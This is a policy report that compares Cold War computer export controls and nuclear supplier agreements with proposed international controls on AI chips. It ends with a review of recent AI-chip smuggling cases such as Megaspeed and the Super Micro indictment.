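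Members accepted the veto mainly because they agreed that the Soviet Union threatened them. American aid also helped, because a 1951 law let the United States cut it off for countries that sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc. The system was weaker where members disagreed about the threat. They had stricter rules for China than for the Soviet Union until 1957, when Britain unilaterally dropped the extra restrictions and others followed.

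Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, dates the decline of support for a tight embargo to the 1960s. Washington's overuse of sanctions, European competition with American manufacturers and quarrels between US agencies contributed to the decline. After the Soviet Union collapsed, CoCom's members could not agree on which countries the controls should target, and they disbanded CoCom in March 1994.

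CoCom's effect is hard to measure. McLoughlin and Fergusson see it in the "woeful state" of Soviet-bloc technology at the end of the Cold War. Johnston cites a 1991 study by the American and Russian academies of sciences, which found that Russian manufacturers could not yet match the 386 processor, by then standard in American desktop computers. But central planning held back Soviet industry in many fields that CoCom did not control, so the gap is only weak evidence that the embargo worked.

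### Wassenaar: common lists, separate licenses

Negotiations over a replacement included Russia, Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Slovakia, all former targets of the controls. Odessey (1995), in *Relaxation of Export Controls on Computers Will Go Ahead*, reported that the United States wanted members to consult each other before shipping sensitive goods. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which began in 1996 and now has 42 members, does not require this. Governments agree on control lists by consensus, make their own licensing decisions and report some of them afterward.

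Suppose Germany refuses to sell a machine tool to a company in a third country, and Italy then approves an essentially identical sale. According to the Arms Control Association, Wassenaar members should report such an approval within 60 days if the refusal was less than three years old, but they are not required to refuse the sale. Germany would probably learn that it had lost the order only after the machine had shipped.

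Consensus caused a different problem after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Russia could block additions to the lists, including technologies that other members wanted to keep from its army. Expelling Russia would require every member's agreement, and Russia would not vote for its own removal, according to an analysis cited in the trade publication WorldECR (2024). Members had given up CoCom's veto over individual sales but kept a veto over the rules, and they had admitted a country that many of them came to regard as an enemy.

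Several governments have responded by adopting the blocked controls outside Wassenaar. In September 2024 BIS began requiring licenses to export items such as quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment to any country, with an exception for countries with equivalent controls. If Japan adopts the same control on a quantum computer, BIS can add Japan to the exception for that item, and American companies can ship it there without a license. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* counts eleven countries that had adopted or announced such controls, including Japan, Australia and nine in Europe.

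The European Union's common list normally followed what the multilateral regimes had formally adopted, so the EU first needed a legal way to add other controls. In May 2024, EU ministers supported finding a way to add controls that Russia alone was blocking, according to Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* (2024). In November 2025, the EU added several such items to its list, including quantum computers and chipmaking equipment.

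Unlike the AI Diffusion Rule, this arrangement gives governments a clear reason to adopt controls and shows them how to earn better treatment. It also needs no consensus, so a government that disagrees can stay out but cannot block it. But BIS decides whose controls count as equivalent, and each country still licenses its own exports. BIS left AI chips out of the 2024 exception, and its 2026 rules for those chips rely on American lists of countries and companies.

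### The agreement with Japan

Cray Research, an American company, introduced the first supercomputers in the mid-1970s, and by the early 1980s Japanese companies could make them too. CoCom restricted sales only to communist countries, so an Indian or Israeli weapons laboratory could still have bought a supercomputer. In 1984 the American and Japanese governments agreed to coordinate their controls on sales to third countries. All the major manufacturers were in the United States or Japan, so the agreement covered nearly the whole market.

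The two governments revised the terms several times. In June 1991, White House press secretary Fitzwater (1991) announced terms that defined a supercomputer as any machine above 195 MTOPS, or million theoretical operations per second. (An H100 performs about five million times as many operations per second, though on numbers with fewer bits.) The governments would consult each other before every export to a country that posed a security or proliferation risk, and the buyer would have to accept strict safeguards.

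These safeguards were much more intrusive than the current conditions on AI chips. *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996), from the Bureau of Export Administration, which later became BIS, lists 36 conditions that officials could choose from. They could require the buyer to post guards, log every job and let the seller's staff inspect programs before they ran. Only the seller's representatives could access the operating system's source code. An independent consultant could audit the site every quarter at the buyer's expense, and the buyer's government had to certify the plan. According to *Between a Rock and a Hard-Drive* (Arquilla, 1996), American technicians typically ran the machine in a separate facility and the buyer received only the results. Banks, insurers and airline reservation systems usually got lighter conditions.

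Johnston judges that the controls worked until the mid- to late 1980s. Manufacturers built few supercomputers, and each was large and needed the manufacturer's help for years, so a buyer would have struggled to obtain or run one in secret. Smaller machines then began to reach similar speeds.

Commercial rivalry strained the agreement from the start. American manufacturers complained that Japan enforced the rules loosely and let Japanese companies sell where American ones could not. In 1993 the Clinton administration announced it would raise the limit to 2,000 MTOPS. Japan protested and would accept only 1,500, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, and the American limit was also 1,500 until 1996. American companies then complained that Japan was too strict, and suspected it of protecting its manufacturers from competition.

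By 1995 Washington wanted a much higher limit. The Wisconsin Project's *Japan Should Refuse American Pressure to Decontrol Supercomputers* (1995), an opinion article by a group that opposed the change, quotes a State Department memo that proposed ending the agreement unless Japan accepted an "acceptable" level. President Clinton announced the new policy in October without Japan's approval, which Arquilla says the agreement required. In December American officials said talks with Japan had "successfully concluded", but would not say whether Japan had adopted the new limits. Japan could delay the loosening of American controls but not prevent it.

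### Four tiers of countries

The new American rules took effect in January 1996. They sorted every country into one of four tiers, each with its own limit on the power of a single computer.

| Tier | Examples | When exporters needed a license |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Mexico, Australia | Never |
| 2 | Poland, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil, South Africa | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
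| 3 | China, Russia, India, Israel, Pakistan | Above 7,000 MTOPS, or 2,000 for military and weapons-related buyers |
| 4 | Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Cuba | Practically always, and officials generally refused |

Unlike the AI Diffusion Rule, these tiers did not limit how many machines a country could buy. A Chinese university could order ten 6,000-MTOPS computers as easily as one.

The administration relied heavily on a Stanford University study, which concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already too common to control and that 7,000-MTOPS computers would be by 1997. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the study had no data to show that the machines were uncontrollable and lacked the assessment the government had requested of what China or Russia could do with them. The study's main author said the government had too little information for such an assessment. Officials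 then set the tiers without analyzing the threat themselves and could not explain why they had chosen 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers.

The number of approved licenses fell from 395 in fiscal 1995 to 42 in fiscal 1997. Exporters now had to decide for themselves whether a Chinese buyer was civilian or military, often without the intelligence the government had. Some made serious mistakes. GAO reported that Russia's nuclear weapons program illegally received 17 American computers, and an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid the maximum fine of $8.5 million. A Hong Kong distributor of Sun Microsystems sold a computer that ended up at a Chinese military research institute. China returned it in 1997. After two years of talks, Russia agreed only to move its IBM machines to a commercial computing center in the same closed city.

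### Notices and inspections

Congress responded in November 1997 with the defense authorization act for fiscal 1998. The act required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. Commerce and several other agencies then had ten days to object, and if any of them did, the exporter had to apply for a license. The government also had to inspect every such computer after delivery.

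In the first year, the Commerce Department completed only about a quarter of the inspections. GAO's follow-up report, *Export Controls*, found that officials had checked 104 of the 390 computers that exporters shipped in fiscal 1998. All 104 passed, but an inspector could generally confirm only that the computer was in the right place. GAO had warned in 1998 that inspectors lacked computer training and that users could easily hide what they were running. Commerce officials told GAO that they no longer reviewed usage logs and did not use remote monitoring or make visits at short notice, although license conditions allowed all three.

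China did not allow inspections until it reached an agreement with the United States in 1998, and access remained difficult afterward. In January 2002 a Commerce Department official testified that about 700 inspections were overdue, some for computers that no longer needed to be controlled. He or she also testified that Chinese authorities had refused access to advanced machines. Britain, France and Germany did the checks themselves instead of admitting American inspectors, and sent the results to the United States. An agreement on AI chips could use the same method among governments that trust each other.

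### Limits that followed the market

While inspectors fell behind, the administration kept raising the limits.

| Announced | Tier 2 limit (MTOPS) | Tier 3 limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 20,000 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 33,000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 45,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | None | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | None | 190,000 |

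The tier 3 limit rose 27-fold in a little over six years, doubling about every 16 months. By 2002 it was nearly a thousand times the 195 MTOPS threshold that the United States and Japan set for a supercomputer in 1991. The separate limit for military buyers rose to 6,500 MTOPS in 1999 and ended in August 2000. In January 2001 President Clinton merged the first two tiers.

Officials set the limits by looking at what companies were about to sell. In August 2000 they expected computers with eight ordinary processors, rated at 26,000 MTOPS, to be widely available within months, so they set the limit at 28,000. The 2002 limit of 190,000 matched a popular server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) objected that the law also required the president to consider the military uses of such computers. The August 2000 report to Congress covered only 22 of the 172 military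 applications that an earlier government-sponsored study had found running on machines up to the new limit. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) also called for more thorough analysis of the 2002 limit.

The administration replied, reasonably, that requiring a license for computers anyone can buy in a shop costs sellers money and protects nobody. By 1999 American companies were planning single chips above 2,000 MTOPS, the level at which Congress required notices and inspections. The president could raise that level, but at first the law required him to wait six months after justifying the change to Congress. Ordinary desktop computers reached 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS by 2004.

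But American companies had created much of this availability themselves. In a companion report, also called *Export Controls* (1998), GAO found that American manufacturers had few foreign competitors, all from countries with similar controls, and the manufacturers reported losing no sales to them in tier 3 countries. At least in 1998, the US government could probably have kept tighter limits on complete high-end machines without American companies losing the market to Japanese or German ones.

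By 2000 that no longer mattered much, because buyers could link many weak computers into a strong one, and GAO called the whole system "ineffective" as a result. Engineers had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit for a single machine, from parts that needed no license. An Indian computing center on a US blacklist advertised its own cluster design. The difficulty of running clusters slowed users down but did not stop them. Scientists at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build because operators had to do by hand much of what a manufacturer's software would have automated.

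GAO and two expert panels recommended dropping MTOPS as a measure, and President Clinton said in 2001 that he favored ending the computer controls. He kept them because the law required it, and in 2003 the House of Representatives narrowly voted against repealing that law. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gradually relaxed the rules instead. Its *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) raised the general control level to 190,000 MTOPS to match a change in the Wassenaar list. In April 2006, BIS adopted a new performance measure from Wassenaar and deleted the section of its regulations on high performance computers.

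### How far does the comparison with AI chips go?

AI clusters differ from 1990s clusters most in who makes their parts. The 1990s clusters used processors that factories made by the million for ordinary office computers, so no government could keep them from China. AI clusters are built from the controlled chips themselves, and TSMC makes most of those for a handful of designers. BIS has been able to keep its main threshold at 4,800 since 2022, although Nvidia's B200 now exceeds seven times that level. Buyers can still link weaker chips, but BIS also controls many of those through its limits on performance density.

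This advantage may not last. Arquilla observed in 1996 that India, which the United States had long refused to supply, had built faster computers than Russia or China, and concluded that denial can encourage a country to develop its own. The Indian machines were still far behind American ones. If Chinese companies learned to make leading AI chips in large numbers and exported them, BIS would have to choose, as it did in 2000, between raising its limits and keeping controls that buyers could get around.

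In the 1990s officials raised the export limits on computers because powerful machines had become common. AI chips become common too, but better training methods are a reason to lower the limits, because they let the same chip do more. Officials who followed only the market, as they did in 2000, would loosen controls on chips that were becoming more useful for training AI.

Remote use was also much easier to control when a supercomputer had a few dozen known users. The standard conditions in 1996 generally banned terminals outside the building unless officials approved them, and approved terminals needed a dedicated line and strict limits on computing time. The regulations still required security safeguards for computers in August 2026, according to CustomsMobile. But a modern cloud company's business is serving remote customers, perhaps thousands of them, and a visiting engineer could not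 approve every program they run. Inspections are now easier in one respect, because many of the most important chips sit in a few very large data centers, where a single visit can cover tens of thousands of them.

The agreement with Japan is the closest precedent for a deal among chip suppliers, and its main problem was that both countries sold the same product. Each change in the limits helped one country's companies against the other's, so each side had reason to doubt the other's motives. Today's suppliers mostly make different products. ASML gains nothing when Nvidia loses a sale in China, which removes one cause of suspicion. It also means that if the Dutch government restricts ASML's machines, it gives up its own company's sales partly to protect the lead of American chip designers.

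## What do nuclear trade agreements show?

The supercomputer agreement suffered because American and Japanese companies were selling the same machines. Nuclear suppliers also compete, yet since the 1970s most of them have insisted on international inspections before they sell a reactor. Advocates of a chip treaty cite this precedent more than any other, and the Secure Chips Agreement takes its main rule from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). But the NPT is only one part of the nuclear system, and the suppliers themselves set some of the strictest conditions on buyers.

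### How the parts fit together

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970. Under its core bargain, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and the nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament and share peaceful nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that nobody diverts civilian material to weapons. Under its system of safeguards, governments declare how much nuclear material they have and where, and inspectors check these declarations using their own measurements, seals and cameras. Scher and colleagues report that the agency runs more than 1,400 cameras and 400 other sensors.

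Article III.2 of the treaty forbids members to export nuclear material, or equipment made specially for producing or processing it, to any state the treaty does not recognize as a nuclear-weapon state, unless the material involved is under safeguards. Belfield reads this as a ban on exports to states that do not comply with IAEA safeguards, but the article requires safeguards only on the material involved in the export. Under the treaty alone, a supplier could sell India a reactor under safeguards while India made bomb material in another.

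The suppliers closed this gap themselves. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. Seven supplier governments began meeting the next year, and their Nuclear Suppliers Group now has 48 members. In 1992 the members agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to states with comprehensive safeguards, which cover all the nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities. The group's guidelines are not legally binding, and each member licenses its own exports, as in the Wassenaar Arrangement. Members can change the guidelines only by consensus.

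The United States adds its own conditions. Under Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, American companies cannot export reactors or reactor fuel until Washington has a "123 agreement" with the buyer's government. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin 2026) explains the nine criteria for such an agreement. The buyer must keep the goods under safeguards permanently, keep them physically secure and never put them to military use. It needs American consent to transfer them to anyone else, or to enrich or reprocess the material. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium that can sustain a chain reaction, and reprocessing extracts plutonium from used fuel. Both can produce material for reactor fuel or the core of a bomb. If the buyer explodes a nuclear device or ends its safeguards agreement, the United States can demand everything back.

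Congress has 90 days to block a normal 123 agreement. The agreement only permits trade, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission still licenses each export. For example, an American company could sell a reactor to the Philippines, whose agreement took effect in July 2024. The treaty and the suppliers' guidelines would allow the sale because the country has comprehensive safeguards, and the commission would issue the license. If the Philippines later wanted France to reprocess the used fuel, it would need US permission first. Unlike 123 agreements, chip agreements have no legally required minimum terms, so the US and UAE governments could set the terms of their chip framework themselves.

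### The UAE renounces enrichment

The UAE's 123 agreement, signed on May 21, 2009, took effect on December 17 and runs for 30 years. The UAE accepted two conditions that American law did not require. It promised not to enrich or reprocess on its territory, and it had to bring the IAEA's Additional Protocol into force before American exports could begin. The protocol lets inspectors look for activities that a government has not declared. If the UAE breaks the promise on enrichment, the United States can end cooperation and demand its goods back.

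Ten days after the agreement took effect, the UAE ordered four reactors from a South Korean consortium. Their design contained American technology, so the UAE needed US cooperation even though the main contract went to South Korea. All four were running by September 2024.

The UAE's terms must also be no less favorable than those of other Middle Eastern countries, according to a side document cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation* (2026). If a neighbor gets a better deal, the UAE can ask to renegotiate its own.

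American officials hoped other countries would copy this "gold standard". But in December 2013 the Obama administration announced that it would not require it of every country. Its 2014 agreement with Vietnam included only a political statement that Vietnam intended to buy its fuel on the world market.

### India gets an exemption

India never signed the NPT, and it tested nuclear weapons again in 1998. The suppliers' 1992 rule therefore barred it from most nuclear trade. The Bush administration wanted India as a strategic partner and a customer, and in 2006 Congress exempted India from some conditions of the Atomic Energy Act.

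The Nuclear Suppliers Group also had to agree. Several smaller members, including Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, wanted trade to stop if India tested another weapon. India repeated its voluntary promise not to test, the United States pressed the members that objected, and on September 6, 2008, the group exempted India. In return, India separated its civilian and military programs and agreed to put 14 of its 22 reactors under safeguards by 2014, leaving the other eight without them.

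The US-India agreement took effect that December and runs for 40 years. It lets India reprocess American-supplied fuel, though only in new plants under IAEA safeguards. India, which is outside the treaty, thus gained a right that the UAE, a member in good standing, gave up the next year. Inspectors gained access to more Indian reactors, but other governments learned that a sufficiently important country could get the rule changed.

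### Khan sells to Iran, Libya and North Korea

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the 1970s for a Dutch subcontractor of the European enrichment company Urenco. He took designs for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, back to Pakistan, along with the names of companies that made the parts. After helping Pakistan build its bomb, he sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

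Pakistan belonged to neither the NPT nor the suppliers' group. Khan's associates had centrifuge parts made in a Malaysian factory and shipped them through Dubai. Malaysia and the UAE were also outside the suppliers' group. In October 2003, American and British intelligence had a ship diverted to Italy, where officials found thousands of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him a day later. The UN Security Council then obliged all countries to control exports of this kind of equipment.

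A chip smuggler could copy Khan's shipping methods more easily than his manufacturing. A good machine shop can make some centrifuge parts, but no small factory can make an H100. As long as that holds, an illegal chip trade depends on diverting chips made by TSMC or another leading manufacturer. However, American officials are again worried about Malaysia.

### The Saudi agreement of 2026

The United States and Saudi Arabia began serious talks in 2012 and spent most of the years since disagreeing about enrichment and the Additional Protocol. They signed a 30-year agreement in July 2026, and the Trump administration sent it to Congress on August 24. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) explains that the agreement requires neither a Saudi promise to forgo enrichment nor the protocol. The two governments will instead spend two years studying whether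 enrichment in Saudi Arabia makes commercial sense. If it does, the United States might build and run a plant there without giving the Saudis access to the technology.

Experts disagree about how dangerous this is. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) warns that the agreement permits enrichment up to 20 percent and that the special inspections replacing the protocol seem to cover only joint US-Saudi sites. Nephew's *The Real U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is Better Than We Thought* (2026) points out that the Saudis cannot enrich above 5 percent without American consent. Both figures can be right if 20 percent is the most Washington could later approve. Nephew also thinks the consent requirements throughout the agreement amount to an American veto over Saudi nuclear projects. The IAEA's director general has called the inspection terms satisfactory,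 but two side letters remain secret.

On December 8, 2026, the US Senate voted 50 to 49 against an attempt to block the nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia. The agreement should take effect on December 14, according to AsiaOne's *US Senate turns away effort to reject Trump's nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026), although the governments must also exchange diplomatic notes. President Trump insists that Saudi Arabia recognize Israel first, but the text does not require this. Democrats will control the next Congress, and sponsors of the bill to block the agreement plan to return to the issue, according to Zengerle's *US Senate narrowly rejects bid to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal* (2026).

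| | India | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | October 2008 | May 2009 | July 2026 |
| Length | 40 years | 30 years | 30 years |
| Enrichment and reprocessing | May reprocess US-supplied fuel in new safeguarded plants | None on its territory | Enrichment possible after a joint study |
| Additional Protocol | In force, in a narrower form | Required before US exports | Not required |

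### What could inspectors count?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) assumes that 8 kilograms of plutonium could be enough for a bomb. It tries to detect the loss of that much within about a month if the material is ready for use in a weapon. In some plants this is very hard. At its design capacity, Japan's Rokkasho plant would separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year from used fuel. A 1 percent error in measuring a year's output would be 80 kilograms, ten times the amount the agency tries to detect.

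Chips are easier to count than nuclear material because they are separate objects with serial numbers, and a dangerous quantity of them is bulky. To perform 10^26 operations in 90 days at 40 percent of peak speed, a developer would need about 32,500 H100s, which would weigh more than 500 tonnes in Nvidia's standard eight-chip servers. But the number of chips needed for a given model keeps falling as algorithms improve, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb is fixed by physics.

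Even with a correct count, inspectors would know little about how the chips are used. At an enrichment plant, inspectors can wipe surfaces and find particles that show, sometimes years later, how far uranium was enriched there. Chips keep no comparable trace of old calculations. Scher and colleagues would therefore require operators to declare their workloads, and might limit the connections between chips so that a cluster could run models but not train large ones. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) notes that inspectors might also need access to code. Companies would probably resist giving that access more than they would resist a visit to count servers.

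Inspectors would also have to look for chips that nobody declares. After the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA learned that Iraq had a secret weapons program alongside its declared sites. The Additional Protocol followed in 1997, and 146 such protocols are now in force. Al Ramiah and colleagues credit the agency with uncovering secret work in Iran and North Korea. Its samples did expose false North Korean declarations in 1992, but an Iranian opposition group publicly revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz before inspectors went there. A chip inspectorate would likewise need tips from intelligence services and informants.

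### Does suppliers' restraint survive competition?

Restraint among nuclear suppliers has lasted best for the most dangerous goods. Under American pressure, France abandoned sales of reprocessing plants to South Korea in 1976 and to Pakistan in 1978. The refusal closed one of Pakistan's routes to a bomb, but Pakistan built its first bombs with enriched uranium instead.

Restraint on reactors has been weaker. After the exemption for India, China agreed to build two more reactors in Pakistan, which does not have comprehensive safeguards. China argued that a deal it made before joining the suppliers' group in 2004 covered the reactors. The United States disagreed, but the group could not stop the sale. Its consensus rule makes it hard to loosen the guidelines formally, but does not let members stop a government from interpreting them generously. The exemption also did little for American sales.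 By the end of 2024, American companies had not built a new reactor in India, partly because Indian law exposed suppliers to large claims after an accident.

The argument over Saudi Arabia was also about competition. Senator Jim Risch warned that the kingdom would turn to China if Congress blocked the deal. The threat was credible because Chinese, French, Korean and Russian companies had been approved to bid on the kingdom's first reactors. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) promotes the agreement largely as a source of exports and jobs. In *A Short Half-Life for the "Gold Standard"*, Lovering (2026) argues that this emphasis changes the purpose of American nuclear exports. The United States sold more than 60 reactors to 17 countries and historically used access to its technology to obtain strict safeguards.

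Nvidia and other chip companies make the same argument about China, but their argument is weaker so far because Chinese firms cannot yet supply leading AI chips at scale. Belfield cites a count of 6 to 59 manufacturers for each type of good on the suppliers' group's dual-use list, while many steps in making AI chips depend on a single company. Chip suppliers can therefore impose stricter conditions than reactor builders can, although the Gulf chip deals suggest that they may not want to.

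### What will buyers give up for a secure supply?

The UAE's agreement shows that a buyer will accept strict limits, but the UAE gave up little, because it had no enrichment program and could buy fuel from several countries. Saudi Arabia has its own uranium and wants to enrich it, and its crown prince has said the kingdom would get a nuclear weapon if Iran did. Saudi Arabia held out for 14 years and got better terms than the UAE, so the UAE can now ask Washington to reopen its own agreement. Chip negotiators could face the same problem with the roles reversed, since the UAE has the better terms on chips and Saudi Arabia may want to match them.

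The nearest equivalent to renouncing enrichment would be a promise not to train the most advanced models. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required this of validated companies from its middle group of countries. Those companies could still have bought access to American models, much as the UAE buys enriched fuel. But while giving up enrichment doesn't limit how much electricity a country can generate, a country that gives up training may fall behind in an industry it hopes to join. It will also have to rely on foreign companies for models that work in its language and are used to run its government offices.

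Suppliers could try to make that dependence safer. The IAEA keeps a bank of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, roughly enough for one large reactor, for members whose supply fails for political reasons. A stockpile of chips would be less useful, because H100s would be outdated in a few years while uranium keeps for decades. A credible chip guarantee would have to be a claim on future production, ideally backed by more than one supplier government.

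A chip agreement would also face the objection that kept India from signing the NPT, which let five states keep their nuclear weapons and denied them to everyone else. Belfield acknowledges that such an agreement could look just as unfair to states without chips.

### How good is the analogy?

Many critics first point out that Nvidia sells millions of AI chips a year to ordinary businesses, whereas few companies have any use for plutonium. Belfield replies that an agreement need only cover the best chips, which he and his colleagues estimated make up less than one in 400,000 of all chips. Such an agreement would exclude the chips in phones and cars, but it would still cover far more items and owners than the IAEA deals with. Inspectors could manage a few hundred large data centers but would struggle with thousands of small ones.

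Ansari adds that border guards can detect radioactive material, while AI chips look like any other electronics. Outsiders could notice the power draw of a large cluster, which would be about 65 megawatts for the 32,500 H100s in the earlier example, at roughly 2 kilowatts per chip. This helps to find a secret data center but not chips being shipped to it, so customs officers would have to rely on paperwork and on technology in the chips themselves.

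Chips also lose their commercial value within years, while a reactor can run for sixty. Belfield argues that this short lifespan keeps buyers dependent on their suppliers, but it would also make a supplier's right to take chips back less useful, since a government that returned five-year-old chips could keep every model it had trained on them. Nuclear institutions also took decades to develop. The IAEA opened in 1957, but its model agreement for comprehensive inspections didn't follow until the early 1970s, and the Additional Protocol until 1997. At that pace, a chip agreement would still be developing its inspections after a dozen generations of chips.

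The most serious technical objection is that the dangerous product is software. Belfield answers that training it takes expensive machines and a great deal of energy, so governments can monitor training much as they monitor enrichment. But once a model is trained, it can be stolen and copied without limit, whereas a bomb's worth of smuggled plutonium makes only one bomb. The nuclear system has survived several failures. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared for the 1970s, though alliances and cost probably explain part of the difference. A chip agreement might not survive even one comparable failure, unless running the stolen model also took large numbers of controlled chips.

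Belfield also answers critics who say that governments do not agree about the danger of AI as they did about nuclear weapons. He expects tests of new models to provide evidence of the danger. Evidence may not be enough, because nuclear agreements and chip controls treat the main rivals differently. Washington and Moscow both had large arsenals when they wrote the NPT and wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. China was already a nuclear power when the United States signed a 123 agreement with it in 1985, and a newer agreement runs until 2045. The United States uses chip controls to try to keep China itself behind, so Beijing has much less reason to help enforce them than Moscow had to support the NPT.

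## Can anyone check where the chips are and who uses them?

National controls, bilateral deals and treaties all depend on someone knowing where exported chips are and who uses them. Nuclear inspectors have had decades to build up comparable knowledge about nuclear material, but officials who license chips still rely mostly on documents from sellers and buyers. American prosecutors allege that some of those documents were false.

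### How much smuggling is there?

In 2025 researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central figure of 140,000. The range is wide because they had to infer the total from scattered evidence, such as press reports about individual sellers. The Financial Times used sales contracts and company filings, and found at least $1 billion of smuggled Nvidia chips in the three months after Washington tightened its controls in April 2025. At about $31,000 per H100, $1 billion would buy 32,000 chips. A year at that rate would come close to the think tank's central figure, although the two estimates cover different periods and newer chips cost more.

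*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites counts by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to particular companies and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. An unknown owner isn't necessarily a smuggler, so these figures only indicate how many chips could be missing without anyone noticing.

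Criminal cases give more precise numbers for a smaller part of the trade. Justice Department investigations in 2025 found that smuggling rings had moved over $160 million of Nvidia chips to China, according to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that also publishes news. In March 2026, the department accused three people of diverting billions of dollars' worth of servers to China, according to its *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. Fox News links all three to the server maker Super Micro Computer and puts the total at $2.5 billion, including $510 million in a few weeks of 2025. In a separate case that month, prosecutors accused three people of trying to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California company and ship them through Thailand, according to MCAC's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to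 Smuggle* (2026).

The Super Micro case matters most for verification because the defendants allegedly showed US inspectors "dummy" servers, replicas of machines that had already gone to China. On December 8, 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced a new indictment that added a Chinese businessman to the case. He allegedly used his own companies to hide that he was ordering servers for Megaspeed and for customers in China. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that one of these companies develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems. Of the three people named in the new indictment, one is awaiting trial and the other two are fugitives, so no court has tested the allegations.

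Adding up the amounts in these cases would not give a reliable total. The December indictment connects the Super Micro servers with Megaspeed, so the sums alleged in the two cases may cover some of the same machines.

### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singapore company founded in 2023, rents out computing power. Nvidia approved it as a partner within four days of its creation, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, reports the allegation that Megaspeed used its regional subsidiaries to pass more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms. That sum would buy about 240,000 H100s at the 2025 price, or fewer of the newer Blackwell chips.

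The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026) gives the official timeline. In May 2025 the department asked Nvidia for its sales records. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list, and federal agents inspected the company in Singapore and interviewed its head. The Justice Department then took over. It asked the Commerce Department to pause its own inquiry, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

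Early in 2026, Indonesian police searched Megaspeed's local subsidiary at the FBI's request. They found no AI chips, and the server racks there seemed never to have been unpacked, as Soeriaatmadja (2026) reported in *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*. His source, an anonymous senior Indonesian official, said that most of Megaspeed's Nvidia hardware had probably gone to Indonesia and that investigators believed much of it had continued to China, possibly by private jet. The search suggests only that nobody had installed chips at that site, and the rest of the account depends on this one official.

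Reuters later obtained some of the company's internal records. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) puts the recorded contracts for controlled Nvidia hardware at $13.3 billion (16.7 billion Singapore dollars). The total includes deposits, loans and linked transactions, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), so it is not the value of the chips Megaspeed received. Many of the dealings were with a Singapore unit of the Chinese company Alibaba, which paid billions in deposits and agreed to use computing power until 2028.

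Kagi News' *Megaspeed records show $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip contracts amid export probe* (2026) points out that the records did not show any hardware reaching China. Alibaba could legally rent chips in Malaysia before November 2026, so a lawful rental business would also have produced contracts like these. A Bloomberg report republished by Free Malaysia Today gives more direct evidence of diversion. It found that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Megaspeed's founder. The chips' presence there does not prove that Megaspeed brought them into China.

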